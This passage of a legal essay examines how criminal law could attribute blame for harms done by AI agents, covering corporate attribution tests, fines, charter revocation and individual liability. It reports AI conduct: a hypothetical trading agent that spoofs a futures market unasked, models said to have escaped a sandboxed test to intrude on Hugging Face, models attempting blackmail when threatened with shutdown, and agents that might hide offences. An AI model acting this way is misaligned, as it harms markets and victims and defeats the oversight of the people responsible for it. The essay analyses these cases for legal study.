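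**The senior manager.** Parliament widened the English test in 2023, but only for economic crimes such as fraud. Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, in force since 29 June 2026, extended the change to all crimes. According to Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the extension went through Parliament quietly and without amendment. An organisation is now guilty if a senior manager commits a crime while acting within their actual or apparent authority. Brightmine's *What is the impact of the Crime and Policing Act 2026* explains that a senior manager is anyone with a significant role in managing the organisation's activities or in deciding how to manage them. Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) adds that job titles do not matter, that a good compliance programme is no defence, and that a company can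 be guilty even when it is the victim of its own manager's crime. Prosecutors can still use the directing-mind test.

**Collective knowledge.** Sometimes no single employee knows enough to be guilty. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank had not filed the reports the law required. The trial judge told the jury to add together what different employees knew. The appeal court approved, because otherwise a company could avoid liability by dividing up its knowledge. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) describes the test as treating the corporation as a "distributed information system". How far the test reaches is uncertain, because the appeal court also found evidence that the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to its duties, and courts have been reluctant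 to find intent by combining what several people innocently knew.

**Organisational fault.** Another approach is to look for fault in how the company runs itself. Under Australia's federal Criminal Code, prosecutors can prove a company's intention, knowledge or recklessness by showing that its "corporate culture" encouraged or tolerated the offence, or that it failed to maintain a culture that required compliance. The UK has instead created separate offences of failing to prevent a crime. These have covered bribery since 2011, helping others to evade tax since 2017 and, for large organisations, fraud since September 2025. Prosecutors must show that an "associated person", such as an employee, committed the underlying crime, for example by paying a bribe to win business for the company. They do not need to show that anyone senior knew. The company can defend itself by proving that it had suitable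 procedures to prevent the crime.

### A trading agent that nobody told to cheat

Imagine a firm called Northgate that tells an AI agent to make as much money as it can by trading copper futures. Before selling 100 contracts, the agent places orders to buy 4,000. Other traders see what looks like heavy demand and raise their bids. The agent then sells its 100 contracts at the higher price and cancels the buy orders. Traders call this spoofing. American law defines it as placing an order with the intent to cancel it before anyone accepts it, and makes it a crime. Nobody at Northgate wanted the agent to do this or knew that it had.

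Software has been used for spoofing before, but with a guilty human behind it. Michael Coscia, the first person an American jury convicted of spoofing, had commissioned programs to do it, and the programmer testified about what Coscia had asked for. Northgate, by contrast, never asked for software that would spoof.

| Test | Northgate on these facts | A change that could make it guilty |
|---|---|---|
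| Any employee | Not guilty. No employee had a guilty mind. | A junior trader learns of the scheme and helps it along to increase profits. |
| Directing mind | Not guilty | The board approves the scheme. |
| Senior manager | Not guilty | The head of trading approves it. |
| Collective knowledge | Not guilty. Nobody knew even part of the scheme. | Employees between them know all the facts, and the offence requires knowledge but not intent. |
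| Organisational fault: corporate culture | Probably not guilty. A bad culture could supply the guilty mind, but no human did the act. | An employee places the orders that the agent recommends. |
| Organisational fault: failure to prevent | Probably not guilty. No associated person committed a crime. | A contractor sets up the agent to defraud other traders for Northgate's benefit. |

The table applies each test as a general model, but in practice the details of each offence also matter. For example, Australian financial law has its own attribution rules, and the UK's failure-to-prevent offences cover only certain crimes.

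The rules differ greatly in how they treat human wrongdoing, but they all fail here because each assumes that a human did the act or had the guilty mind, and most assume both. That assumption was safe for a very long time. Shruti Rajagopalan observes, in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), that for two thousand years legal persons, from Roman associations to Hindu idols, have acted through human officeholders whom the law could find, question, prosecute and replace. Section 250, for instance, depends on this assumption, so it fails when an AI agent runs a trading desk. The agent may have as much influence as many senior managers, but it cannot commit the crime that Northgate would have to answer for.

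A regulator or an injured trader might still bring a civil case against Northgate for poor supervision. Deliberate ignorance also may not protect the firm from prosecution. Alston & Bird (2026) point out that American courts can treat people as knowing a fact if they consciously avoided confirming it. A head of trading who suspected spoofing and switched off the alerts could be treated as knowing about it. But this doctrine applies only if somebody had a suspicion, so it doesn't cover a firm that never thought to look.

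If Northgate tested the agent carefully and watched its trades, one can persuasively argue that there is no gap, because nobody at the firm did anything wrong and so there is no crime to punish. The argument is less persuasive if Northgate did neither. Accepting it would also give a firm a reason to replace a human trader, whose crimes it would be liable for, with an agent whose crimes it would not.

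### The same problem in hacking law

The Hugging Face break-in is a real example of this difficulty. AI models carried out roughly 17,000 actions in under two days, with little or no human direction. The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally punishes people who intentionally or knowingly break into computers or damage them. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion.

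Cohen and colleagues suggest that a company could be liable under the part of the statute that covers someone who intentionally accesses a computer without permission and "recklessly causes damage". They argue that a company could be reckless if it disables a model's safeguards, tells it to find software vulnerabilities and leaves it a route to the internet. They cite *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which an appeal court upheld the conviction of a student whose self-copying program had spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him.

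This may not be enough for a conviction. Under the provision they quote, recklessness is enough for the damage, but the access must be intentional. Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers. OpenAI says it put its models in a test environment with a single restricted link to the outside, and that they escaped by exploiting a flaw in the software that controlled the link. A prosecutor would have to persuade a court either that OpenAI intended the access or that the models' apparent intent counts as OpenAI's.

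British lawyers have noticed a similar problem. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* asks whether it should be an offence to negligently or recklessly release a system that can cause real harm online. The UK's computer misuse law dates from 1990. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports that a Kentucky legislator plans a bill that would stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability. If the bill worked like AB 316, it would remove an excuse, but prosecutors would still have to prove a guilty mind.

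In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) recount in *Operational Agency* that prosecutors found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Mukherjee and Chang warn that blame may instead fall on the nearest human, however little control that person had. Prosecutors did charge the car's safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

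### Counting algorithms as part of the corporate mind

The law professor Mihailis Diamantis would close the gap by changing what counts as the company's mind. His article *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020) borrows an idea from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes what he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address there. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because he uses it much as other people use memory. Diamantis argues that the law should similarly treat an algorithm as part of a company's mind if the company relies on it to do work that employees' minds used to do.

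On this view, a court would ask what the AI agent was doing and, if that amounted to spoofing, treat the intent as Northgate's. It would not have to find a guilty human at the firm or make the agent a legal person. A firm could no longer escape liability by automating its decisions. The proposal also fits cases in which humans and software each contribute to a decision. Neither the any-employee test nor the directing-mind test handles those cases well.

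But Otto can read his notebook, and he put the entries there because he believed them. Nobody at Northgate chose the agent's plans or can read them in the numbers that make up its model. A notebook also stores information, which makes it a better analogy for a company's knowledge than for its intentions. If a bank's software has flagged a suspicious payment, it seems reasonable to say that the bank knows about it. We would need a further argument to say that Northgate intended to deceive other traders because its software found that deception was profitable.

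It is also unclear whose mind the agent belongs to. Otto's notebook is his alone, but thousands of companies may use agents built on the same model. If a shared defect makes those agents spoof, Diamantis's approach could make all of the companies guilty of an intentional crime, even those that had tested their agents thoroughly. A court might limit the rule to companies that had real control over their agents. That would be fairer, but the case would then depend on what the company's people could have done, which is close to asking whether they were careless.

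### Objective standards for "risky agents without intentions"

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that AI programs do not have intentions the way humans do, so a law that depends on intention might let the people who use them escape liability. Instead of looking for a real intention, they propose two methods that courts already use in other areas.

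The law could deal with an AI program's intent in two ways. It could ascribe an intention to the program, presuming that it intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. Or it could judge conduct by an objective standard, which does not depend on what anybody was actually thinking. Where a human would be liable only for acting recklessly, knowingly or on purpose, the people who design, maintain and use an AI program would have to take reasonable care. Where the law already demands more than reasonable care, as it does of a trustee, it would demand the same when an AI does the work. Ayres and Balkin's general principle is that people should not get a lighter duty by using an AI agent in place of a human one.

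Ayres and Balkin support this by considering why the law cares about intention. The US Supreme Court requires proof of a guilty mind before a state can punish someone for making threats, because people might otherwise be afraid to say lawful things. An AI program has no liberty to protect and does not censor itself out of fear, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to give it the same protection.

The weak point in this argument is that the penalty falls on the people and companies behind the program, not on the program itself, and people and companies can be afraid. A developer worried about prosecution might withhold a useful product. A reasonable-care standard reduces the problem, since a careful developer would be safe, but courts may take years to settle what reasonable care means for AI agents.

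The two methods can also give different results in Northgate's case. Lawful traders cancel orders constantly, and any large order may foreseeably move the price a little before they cancel it. Spoofing is a crime because of the intent behind the order, so a court that presumed an AI agent to intend every foreseeable effect of its orders might find spoofing in ordinary trading. Under the reasonable-care standard, which works better here, the court would ask whether Northgate had tested the agent for manipulation and had watched for large orders that disappeared as soon as a smaller trade went through on the other side.

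Others would keep intention but infer it from behaviour. Mukherjee and Chang would treat an AI system's goal-directedness as a stand-in for intent, its ability to predict outcomes as a stand-in for foresight, and its safety features as evidence of the care people took. They would use these to trace responsibility back to humans, without making the AI a legal person. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) likewise proposes factors for deciding when to treat an AI's conduct as intentional. Inferring intent from behaviour could separate spoofing from lawful trading, because prosecutors already use order patterns as evidence against human spoofers. It would show what the agent was trying to do, but a court would still need a reason to blame Northgate for it.

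Carelessness is also a weak basis for convicting a company of a crime of dishonesty. *Algorithmic Criminal Liability in Greenwashing* (2025), on false environmental claims, notes that criminal law has traditionally resisted strict liability for fraud. The same objection applies, less strongly, to negligence, because calling a company a fraudster suggests that it lied, which is different from failing to check its software.

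A separate offence would avoid the false label. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) proposes strict liability for people who give AI agents tasks with commonly known risks, and an offence based on intent for those who knowingly bypass an agent's safeguards. More modestly, the UK could extend its failure-to-prevent offences to acts of an AI agent that would be crimes if a human had done them with the required intent. Northgate would then be guilty of failing to prevent market manipulation unless it proved it had taken reasonable precautions. Prosecutors would still need evidence of what the agent was trying to do, but they would not have to claim that anyone at Northgate had intended it.

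## Punishing something that cannot be jailed

If a court convicted Northgate, it could not send the firm to prison. Whether another punishment would be adequate depends on what punishment is for.

One aim of punishment is deterrence, which means making the penalty for a crime outweigh the benefit, so that this offender and others decide against it. Incapacitation makes the offender unable to repeat the crime, as prison does with a burglar. Condemnation publicly states that something was wrong and who was responsible. Repair means making up for the harm or fixing whatever caused it.

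A fine can deter a company if it is large enough, and it can help repair the harm if the money goes to the victims. It does not incapacitate the company, which can carry on as before once it has paid. It is less clear how well a fine condemns. Samuel Buell, whose work Gomez-Jara (2020) cites, argued that convicting a company deters misconduct by blaming the company itself, but a fine that is tiny compared with the harm may look more like a fee than a condemnation.

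### The deterrence trap

Coffee's 1981 article starts from a simple economic model in which a company considering a crime compares the gain with the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught and convicted. To deter the company, the fine must exceed the gain divided by that chance. If a crime would earn $1 million and the authorities convict one offender in four, the fine has to exceed $4 million.

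The necessary fine can be more than the company owns. A court can imprison a person who is too poor to pay, but it cannot take more from a company than the company has. Coffee called this problem the deterrence trap. He expected cases in which the gain was $10 million or more and the chance of detection was below 10%. Suppose a company faces a 10% chance and owns $30 million in total, including the proceeds of the crime:

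- The fine needed to cancel the gain is $10 million ÷ 0.10 = $100 million.
- The most a court can take is $30 million.
- The largest possible expected penalty is therefore $30 million × 0.10 = $3 million.
- The crime still pays, by $7 million on average.

Raising the legal maximum would not affect this company. The authorities would have to increase the chance of detection to above one in three. Coffee thought detection was often unlikely because many victims of corporate crime never find out about it. Shoppers do not know that a cartel has raised a price, and people who use a toxic product may never learn of the danger.

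The model also assumes that the company makes the decision, but in practice a manager does. Coffee imagined a manager who can win a foreign arms contract only by bribing an official. The manager thinks a conviction would be three times as bad as dismissal, but puts the chance of conviction at 25% and the chance of dismissal for losing the contract at 75%. The expected harm to the manager is therefore equal either way, and slightly more pressure from superiors would make the bribe the better choice. A fine on the company would barely affect this choice, which is partly why Coffee wanted to punish individuals as well.

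### Who pays a company's fine

A fine large enough to deter may also hurt people who had no part in the crime, an effect Coffee called overspill. Shareholders lose money, and lenders' loans become riskier. If the fine threatens the company's survival, managers may lay off staff. A company with little competition can also raise its prices to pass the fine on to the customers legislators wanted to protect.

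Coffee thought this helped explain why judges had been so lenient. After a price-fixing conspiracy among makers of electrical equipment in the 1950s, the average corporate fine was $16,550. Very large penalties can also pressure innocent companies to settle. A company with a 10% chance of losing a $30 million lawsuit has an expected loss of $3 million, so it would save money by settling for $2.5 million even if it had done nothing wrong.

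His solution was to collect large fines in shares. The convicted company would issue new shares to a state fund for crime victims, which could sell them. If the company had nine million shares and the court wanted to take a tenth of its value, the company would issue another million. It would keep its cash, so it would have no new reason to dismiss workers or raise prices. Existing shareholders would bear the loss, because each would own a smaller part of the same business. Senior managers would suffer too, since their stock options would lose value and a large block of shares for sale would make a hostile takeover easier.

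A share fine can also reach more than the company's present assets, because a share price reflects the profits that investors expect. The company in the example has $30 million in assets, but it might be worth $120 million on the stock market. A court could then, in principle, take $100 million by giving the fund five-sixths of the shares. A share fine would not work for a company with poor prospects or one whose shares nobody wants to buy, and it would still punish innocent shareholders. Coffee answered that few shareholders have only one investment, whereas most employees have only one job.

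### PG&E's two sentences

In September 2010 a gas pipeline belonging to the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) exploded in San Bruno, killing eight people and destroying 38 homes. A jury later convicted the company of five pipeline-safety crimes and of obstructing the investigation. According to KQED's *PG&E Gets $3M Fine for San Bruno Blast*, prosecutors originally sought $562 million, but the allegations that would have allowed such a large fine were dismissed. In January 2017 Judge Thelton Henderson fined the company $3 million, the maximum still available. California's utilities regulator had already fined PG&E $1.6 billion.

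Henderson used other penalties to condemn the company. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *PG&E Ordered To Develop Compliance And Ethics Program* lists 10,000 hours of community service, including 2,000 by "high level" employees. PG&E also had to spend up to $3 million on advertisements about its crimes, including about 12,500 television commercials. San Bruno's mayor called the fine "pocket change" but welcomed the commercials, because PG&E had been advertising its commitment to safety.

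Less than two years later, while PG&E was still on probation, a worn hook broke on one of its transmission towers and started the Camp Fire, which destroyed the town of Paradise. PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of manslaughter. Judge Michael Deems said a human being would have faced 90 years in prison (Courthouse News, *Judge Imposes Maximum Penalty on PG&E for 2018 Camp Fire*, 2020). California law capped the fine at $10,000 for each manslaughter charge (Fortune, 2020), and PG&E's total penalty, including fees and costs, was $4 million.

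A heavier sentence for the first disaster might not have prevented the second. Henderson's order for a compliance programme concerned gas pipelines, but the Camp Fire started on an electricity line. The district attorney also said that many of the decisions behind the fire were made in the 1980s, 1990s and 2000s. Still, neither criminal fine can have mattered much to a company that later agreed to pay $25.5 billion for wildfire losses.

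Part of that money was a rough test of Coffee's idea, though it was paid in a civil settlement and not as a fine. PG&E promised fire victims $13.5 billion, half of it in shares. When the company left bankruptcy in 2020, KQED's *PG&E Exits Bankruptcy, Pays $5 Billion Into Wildfire Fund* reported that weak share prices had reduced the estimated value of the victims' trust to about $11 billion. The shares later recovered. After the trust sold the last of them, the American Bankruptcy Institute's *PG&E Fire Victims Will Soon Receive Final Compensation* put the trust's assets at just over $14 billion. That was still not enough to cover the victims' losses. By 30 September 2026, the trust had paid $13.72 billion, about 70% of the $19.57 billion it had awarded (Fire Victim Trust, 2026).

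Paying in shares let PG&E keep cash, but it also turned people who had lost their homes into investors in the company responsible. Coffee's version would avoid some of this, because the shares would go to a general fund for victims of many crimes. Shares also did not prevent all overspill in California, where utility customers are paying $2.50 a month on their bills to cover half of a separate $21 billion fund for future wildfire claims.

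### The corporate death penalty

American prosecutors have another reason to hesitate before seeking to convict a large firm, because a conviction can close it and put its employees out of work. In June 2002 a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice by destroying documents about Enron, an energy company that had collapsed in an accounting scandal. The court fined Andersen only $500,000, but the firm agreed to stop auditing public companies, which in effect closed it. Ainslie's *Indicting corporations revisited* reports that about 28,000 people in the United States lost their jobs. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, after the firm had collapsed. According to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Arthur Andersen Corporate Criminal Liability*, prosecutors had offered Andersen a deferred prosecution agreement, with no guilty plea, but the firm had refused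 it.

Many lawyers took this to mean that a conviction, or even a charge, could kill a company. Markoff (2012), in *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, studied publicly traded companies convicted between 2001 and 2010 and found none that had failed because of the conviction. Corporate Crime Reporter's *The Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* gives figures from a draft of his article. Of 51 companies, 36 were still trading much as before, 11 had merged or found a buyer on favourable terms, and four had failed for other reasons.

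These figures probably understate the danger, because prosecutors who feared another Andersen could offer settlements to the most vulnerable companies, which would then not appear among the 51. Andersen was also unusual because it sold audits, which are worth little without a reputation for honesty, whereas a convicted carmaker can go on selling cars. Markoff would therefore keep deferred prosecution for companies whose core business a conviction would threaten, and prosecute more of the others. Coffee (2022), in *Crime and the Corporation*, also thinks corporate criminal liability could deter crime but largely fails to do so today, partly because companies get generous sentence reductions for compliance plans that did not work.

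In many American states, the attorney general can also ask a judge to end a company's existence by revoking its charter or cancelling its registration. This is the closest the law comes to incapacitating a company, but Open Casebook's *Corporate Death Penalty* (2024) describes it as a rare remedy for severe and continual crimes. Nebraska used it against a distillery monopoly in 1890. In 2018 a Delaware court cancelled the companies behind Backpage, a website that had repeatedly carried advertisements for prostitution and child exploitation, but federal authorities had seized the site several months earlier. Hall, in *Quo Warranto in the Aftermath of Loper Bright*, calls the procedure "long underused and forgotten" and thinks states could use it again against large companies.

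Revoking a company's charter, nicknamed the "corporate death penalty," might do less than that name suggests. Closing a large company would severely harm people who had no part in the crime. Dissolving a company also does not remove the people or habits that led to the crime, so those who ran it could register a new one and start again.

Research on deterring companies is mixed. Braithwaite (1982), in *The Limits of Economism in Controlling Harmful Corporate Conduct*, argued that deterrence and incapacitation could be quite effective against corporate crime, though they were largely discredited for ordinary crime. A 2016 review by Natalie Schell-Busey, Sally Simpson and colleagues found no consistent effect from punitive sanctions alone, but a clearer one from combining several kinds of measures. This fits Coffee's model, because inspections can raise the chance of detection, and when that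 chance is close to zero, no fine a company can afford is large enough to make up for it.

### Threatening an AI agent

An AI agent that owns nothing is an extreme case of the deterrence trap, because it cannot pay any fine. A court or regulator would need another way to affect it, such as cutting off its computing power, limiting its permissions, or ordering its developer to retrain or delete it.

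Arbel and colleagues argue that agents do have something to lose. Their resource constraint thesis runs:

1. AI agents pursue goals and adjust their plans to obstacles and costs. An agent on a slow computer, for instance, may move its work to the cloud.
2. Whatever its goal, an agent needs resources such as money, energy and, above all, computing power.
3. If causing harm would cost an agent more of these resources than it would gain, a competent agent that knows this will avoid the harm.

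The argument does not require an agent to feel fear or respect the law. AI safety researchers have long warned that agents with almost any goal will try to acquire resources. Arbel and colleagues treat this tendency as a way to control the agents.

The threat of punishment works only if the agent controls resources that a court can take. Arbel and colleagues would therefore let companies run by AI hold money and computing power. They explain in *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, that the state could confiscate these assets or set conditions on their use.

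Coffee's arithmetic would still apply. If such a company held $1 million and could gain $1 million from a fraud with a 10% chance of detection, the threat of losing everything would not be enough to deter it. Legislators could require it to hold more capital, but whoever provided the money would then have a reason to supervise the agent, so some of the deterrence would come from the human investor.

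Court cases also take a long time. Henderson sentenced PG&E more than six years after the San Bruno explosion. An AI agent created to sell 100 copper contracts by Friday has no use for computing power six years from now, so the threat of losing it then should not affect its plans. The resource argument works much better for an agent that runs a business for years than for a sub-agent that lasts ten minutes.

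The evidence that current AI models respond to legal threats is suggestive at best. Arbel and colleagues have built an online simulation that lets sceptics change the legal incentives and watch how language models react. A model that weighs a penalty described in a simulation may not do the same in real work, where it would have to know the law and estimate its own chance of being caught. Arbel and colleagues also cite experiments in which models responded to the threat of a shutdown by attempting blackmail rather than by behaving better. Human offenders also destroy evidence and intimidate witnesses to avoid punishment. If an agent would lose less by hiding an offence than by giving up the gain, a heavier penalty may give it a stronger reason to hide, which lowers the chance of detection and makes deterrence harder still.

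Some measures, such as limiting permissions, incapacitate the agent directly and do not depend on how it reacts to a threat. If Northgate's agent could never have more than 200 contracts on order at once, it could not place misleading orders for 4,000. The deployer could make that change in an afternoon and reverse it if the limit proved too strict.

Retraining the underlying model can correct a shared defect in every agent built on it, but the model may learn too narrow a lesson. Arbel and colleagues compare this to a puppy that is scolded for urinating in the living room and concludes that the bedroom is "fair game". Similarly, a trading model trained not to cancel large orders might mislead the market in another way.

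Deleting an agent has much the same weakness as dissolving a company, because the next copy may have the same flaw, as with the Hugging Face agents.

### Whether deletion is punishment

In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, Abbott and Sarch (2019) consider cases in which an AI does something that would be a crime if a person did it, and no human behind it is criminally responsible. They answer the usual objection, that an AI is incapable of guilt, by arguing that criminal law already convicts companies by attributing other people's mental states to them, and sometimes convicts without proof of a guilty mind. They think AI punishment is possible in principle and might help to deter crime and condemn wrongdoing, but they reject it because it would require radical legal changes and could have significant costs. They prefer modest changes to the criminal law for people, perhaps with broader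 civil liability.

Another objection to deletion is that it is repair, not punishment. When a carmaker recalls a car with faulty brakes, nobody thinks it is punishing the car. Engineers would have the same reason to delete or retrain a dangerous agent even if nobody were to blame for its behaviour. American regulators have ordered companies to delete models built on improperly obtained data without treating the models as offenders.

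When a company pays a fine, the people who own and run it can feel the loss and understand the blame. A defender of AI punishment would overlook them in arguing that we call the fine a punishment even though the company itself feels nothing. Deleting a valuable agent might hurt its owner in a similar way, but if that is the purpose, fining the owner would be simpler and would let the court choose the amount. Deletion costs the owner whatever the agent was worth, which may have little to do with the harm it caused.

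The best remaining argument for punishing the agent itself is that the public may want it. In *Till I can get my satisfaction*, Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025) warn of a "satisfaction gap" if the legal response to harm by AI does not match what people expect. They leave open what would satisfy victims. After San Bruno, victims wanted individuals condemned. Sue Bullis, who lost her husband, son and mother-in-law in the explosion, said she would have liked to see senior executives go to prison.

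## Holding individual people responsible inside the organisation

Other cases have ended as San Bruno did, with a fine on the company and no executive in prison. General Motors concealed defects in its cars for years, and more than a hundred people died as a result. In 2015 it agreed to pay $900 million under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors file charges but drop them later if the company keeps to its terms. *The Metamorphosis of Corporate Criminal Prosecutions* (Garrett, 2016) points out that no employee was charged. The money came from shareholders, few of whom can have known about the defects.

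A fine on the company can still affect managers indirectly, because shareholders may dismiss them or cut their pay. But court cases are slow, and the managers who made the decision that led to the fine may have left years earlier with their bonuses. A manager who expects to be gone by then has little reason to worry about a fine.

### How often prosecutors charge individuals

Garrett counted 306 agreements between American federal prosecutors and companies from 2001 to 2014. Some were deferred prosecution agreements and others were non-prosecution agreements, in which prosecutors file no charges. Prosecutors also charged individuals in 104 of these cases (34%), for a total of 414 people, mostly middle managers. Those who went to prison received 40 months on average, but more than 40% received no prison time.

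These figures do not show that a guilty executive escaped at two-thirds of the companies, because in some of them, as at the Bank of New England, no single employee may have known enough to be guilty. Still, in *The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Garrett describes the company as a kind of scapegoat that takes the blame while individual culprits go free. But he thinks prosecuting individuals is not an adequate substitute for prosecuting companies.

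In 2015 the US Justice Department announced that companies would get credit for cooperating only if they identified everyone involved in the misconduct. Garrett doubted that prosecutors could check this, since they rely on the company's own investigation to learn who did what. A company might give up somebody junior, or what Sally Yates, the official behind the policy, called "the vice president in charge of going to jail", to protect its leaders.

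Legislators and courts have tried to make senior people easier to hold responsible by punishing officers who could have prevented a violation, requiring officers to certify information personally, and assigning duties to named managers in advance.

### Officers who could have prevented a violation

Joseph Dotterweich ran a company in Buffalo that bought drugs from manufacturers and sold them under its own label. Some of the drugs it shipped were substandard or mislabelled, though prosecutors did not claim that he knew about the shipments. The jury could not agree whether the company was guilty, but it convicted Dotterweich. In 1943 the Supreme Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four. The food and drug statute did not require a guilty mind, and the court held that it covered anyone with a "responsible share" in the illegal transaction. Lawyers call this rule the responsible corporate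 officer doctrine.

The court explained the doctrine further in *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rodents in its Philadelphia warehouse and later in its Baltimore warehouse, and wrote to Park about Baltimore. When they returned to Baltimore, they still found signs of rodents. Park said he had left the problem to subordinates he trusted. The court upheld his conviction because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and had failed to do so. It allowed officers to argue in defence that they were powerless to prevent a violation.

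Park was fined $250. Sentences are usually modest, but they can be heavier. After a salmonella outbreak in 2010, Jack and Peter DeCoster, who ran the egg company responsible, each received three months in jail, although prosecutors did not prove that they knew the eggs were contaminated. Prosecutors use the doctrine sparingly, mostly in fields such as food, medicines and pollution. With so few cases, it is hard to tell whether the doctrine has made executives more careful.

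### Personal certification

After accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required the chief executive and chief financial officer of each listed company to personally certify its quarterly and annual reports. They must state that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no materially false statement, and that they have evaluated the company's controls over what it discloses. An officer who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to ten years in prison, or twenty if the violation was wilful.

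Convictions for false certification have been rare. The first chief executive to stand trial on this charge was Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company. HealthSouth had overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion, and five of its former finance chiefs pleaded guilty. Scrushy's lawyers argued that his subordinates had hidden the fraud from him, and in 2005 a jury acquitted him. His signature made it hard for him to deny responsibility for the accounts, but prosecutors still had to prove that he knew they were false.

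Many executives now ask the managers below them to sign similar statements about their own departments. This may reveal problems sooner, but managers can also sign after checking very little. The effect of the signatures alone is hard to judge because the same Act also tightened the rules on auditing and internal controls.

### Duties assigned in advance

A British parliamentary commission concluded that senior bankers had avoided blame for the 2008 financial crisis by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. In its words, "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". The UK's Senior Managers Regime, which started with banks in 2016, therefore settles who is responsible for what before anything goes wrong. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and regulators must normally approve the appointment. If the firm breaks a rule in that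 manager's area, regulators can penalise the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

The regime seems to have changed behaviour, although most of the evidence comes from people with an interest in saying so. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, surveyed senior managers for its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), and 94% said that the regime had improved behaviour in the industry. The PRA itself advised caution about a regulator's survey of the firms it regulates, and Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, noted that the sample covered less than a tenth of those firms. A separate survey of bank employees found a smaller improvement, with the share who agreed that their senior leaders take responsibility, especially when things go wrong, rising from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019.

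Penalties are rare. By October 2020 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers and markets, had opened 34 investigations involving senior managers and imposed one fine (FCA, 2020). By then the regime covered about 49,000 firms, though most had come under it less than a year earlier. The FCA's *Reference Case Number*, a reply to a later request for information, lists the outcomes of 30 cases closed between January 2022 and late 2024. Two ended in a fine or public censure and 28 (93%) in no formal action. The law firm HSF Kramer (2024) compared that share with the FCA chief executive's aim that only a third of cases end without action.

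An investigation can be unpleasant enough to deter people even if it ends without a penalty. But regulators seem to receive few reports about senior people. McNulty writes in *Number of FCA complaints about bosses ‘suspiciously’ low* that only 96 of more than 15,000 reports of misconduct over three years concerned City bosses.

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620 after a failed move to a new IT system in 2018. Linklaters notes that regulators had already fined TSB itself £48.5 million. Abarca had relied on a supplier's assurances that it was ready, without making sure that the bank checked them properly. A manager could easily make the same mistake with a developer's assurances about an AI agent.

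Personal liability can also work when the company is short of money. Linklaters' *New SMCR fine* describes how the PRA only censured Wyelands Bank, which was winding down and short of funds, but fined its former chief executive, Iain Hunter, £119,000. According to A&O Shearman's *Former Chief Executive of bank fined for failing to take "reasonable steps"*, the case against him was only the third successful one against a senior manager under the conduct rules since 2016.

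### Blaming the nearest human

The opposite error is to blame whoever was closest to the accident. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and its makers.

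One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to make sense of confusing signals within minutes. They made serious mistakes, but they had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude because the autopilot normally did it.

The 2018 Uber crash in Arizona is a harder case. The test car hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking down, and police said she was streaming a television programme on her phone. She pleaded guilty in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, while Uber faced no charges.

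Federal accident investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but they also criticised Uber. Uber's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian, partly because it was not designed to account for people crossing outside a marked crossing. Uber had turned off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. It had also reduced the crew from two people to one and did too little to check that drivers were paying attention.

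Vasquez therefore fits Elish's description only in part. She had one main job, and her brake pedal worked. But people are bad at watching a machine that almost always performs well, and managers at Uber had decided that one person would do the watching alone. The criminal case addressed her lapse but not their decisions.

Either error could happen at Northgate, the imaginary firm whose AI agent misled the copper market. Northgate might pay a fine while the executive who launched the agent without testing it keeps a bonus. Or it might dismiss the trainee whose job was to click "approve" on the agent's orders. The trainee would be easy to find, because their name would be beside every order in the log.

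### One supervisor and a thousand agents

British financial regulators have said that responsibility for AI agents stays with firms and their senior managers, as Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reported in November. How well this works depends on what the managers can still control. The FCA's *The Mills Review*, published in July 2026, divides AI use into five levels and finds that the Senior Managers Regime works well at the first three, where people still make the decisions. Oversight becomes harder at the fourth level, where AI prepares a decision and a person authorises it. At the fifth, where AI acts within set limits and a person only monitors it, "meaningful human control" is likely to be difficult to prove.

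A named person would need four things before it was fair to blame them for what an AI agent did:

- **Knowledge** of what the agent can do and how it has failed before.
- **Authority** to stop it, without needing permission from someone whose bonus depends on it.
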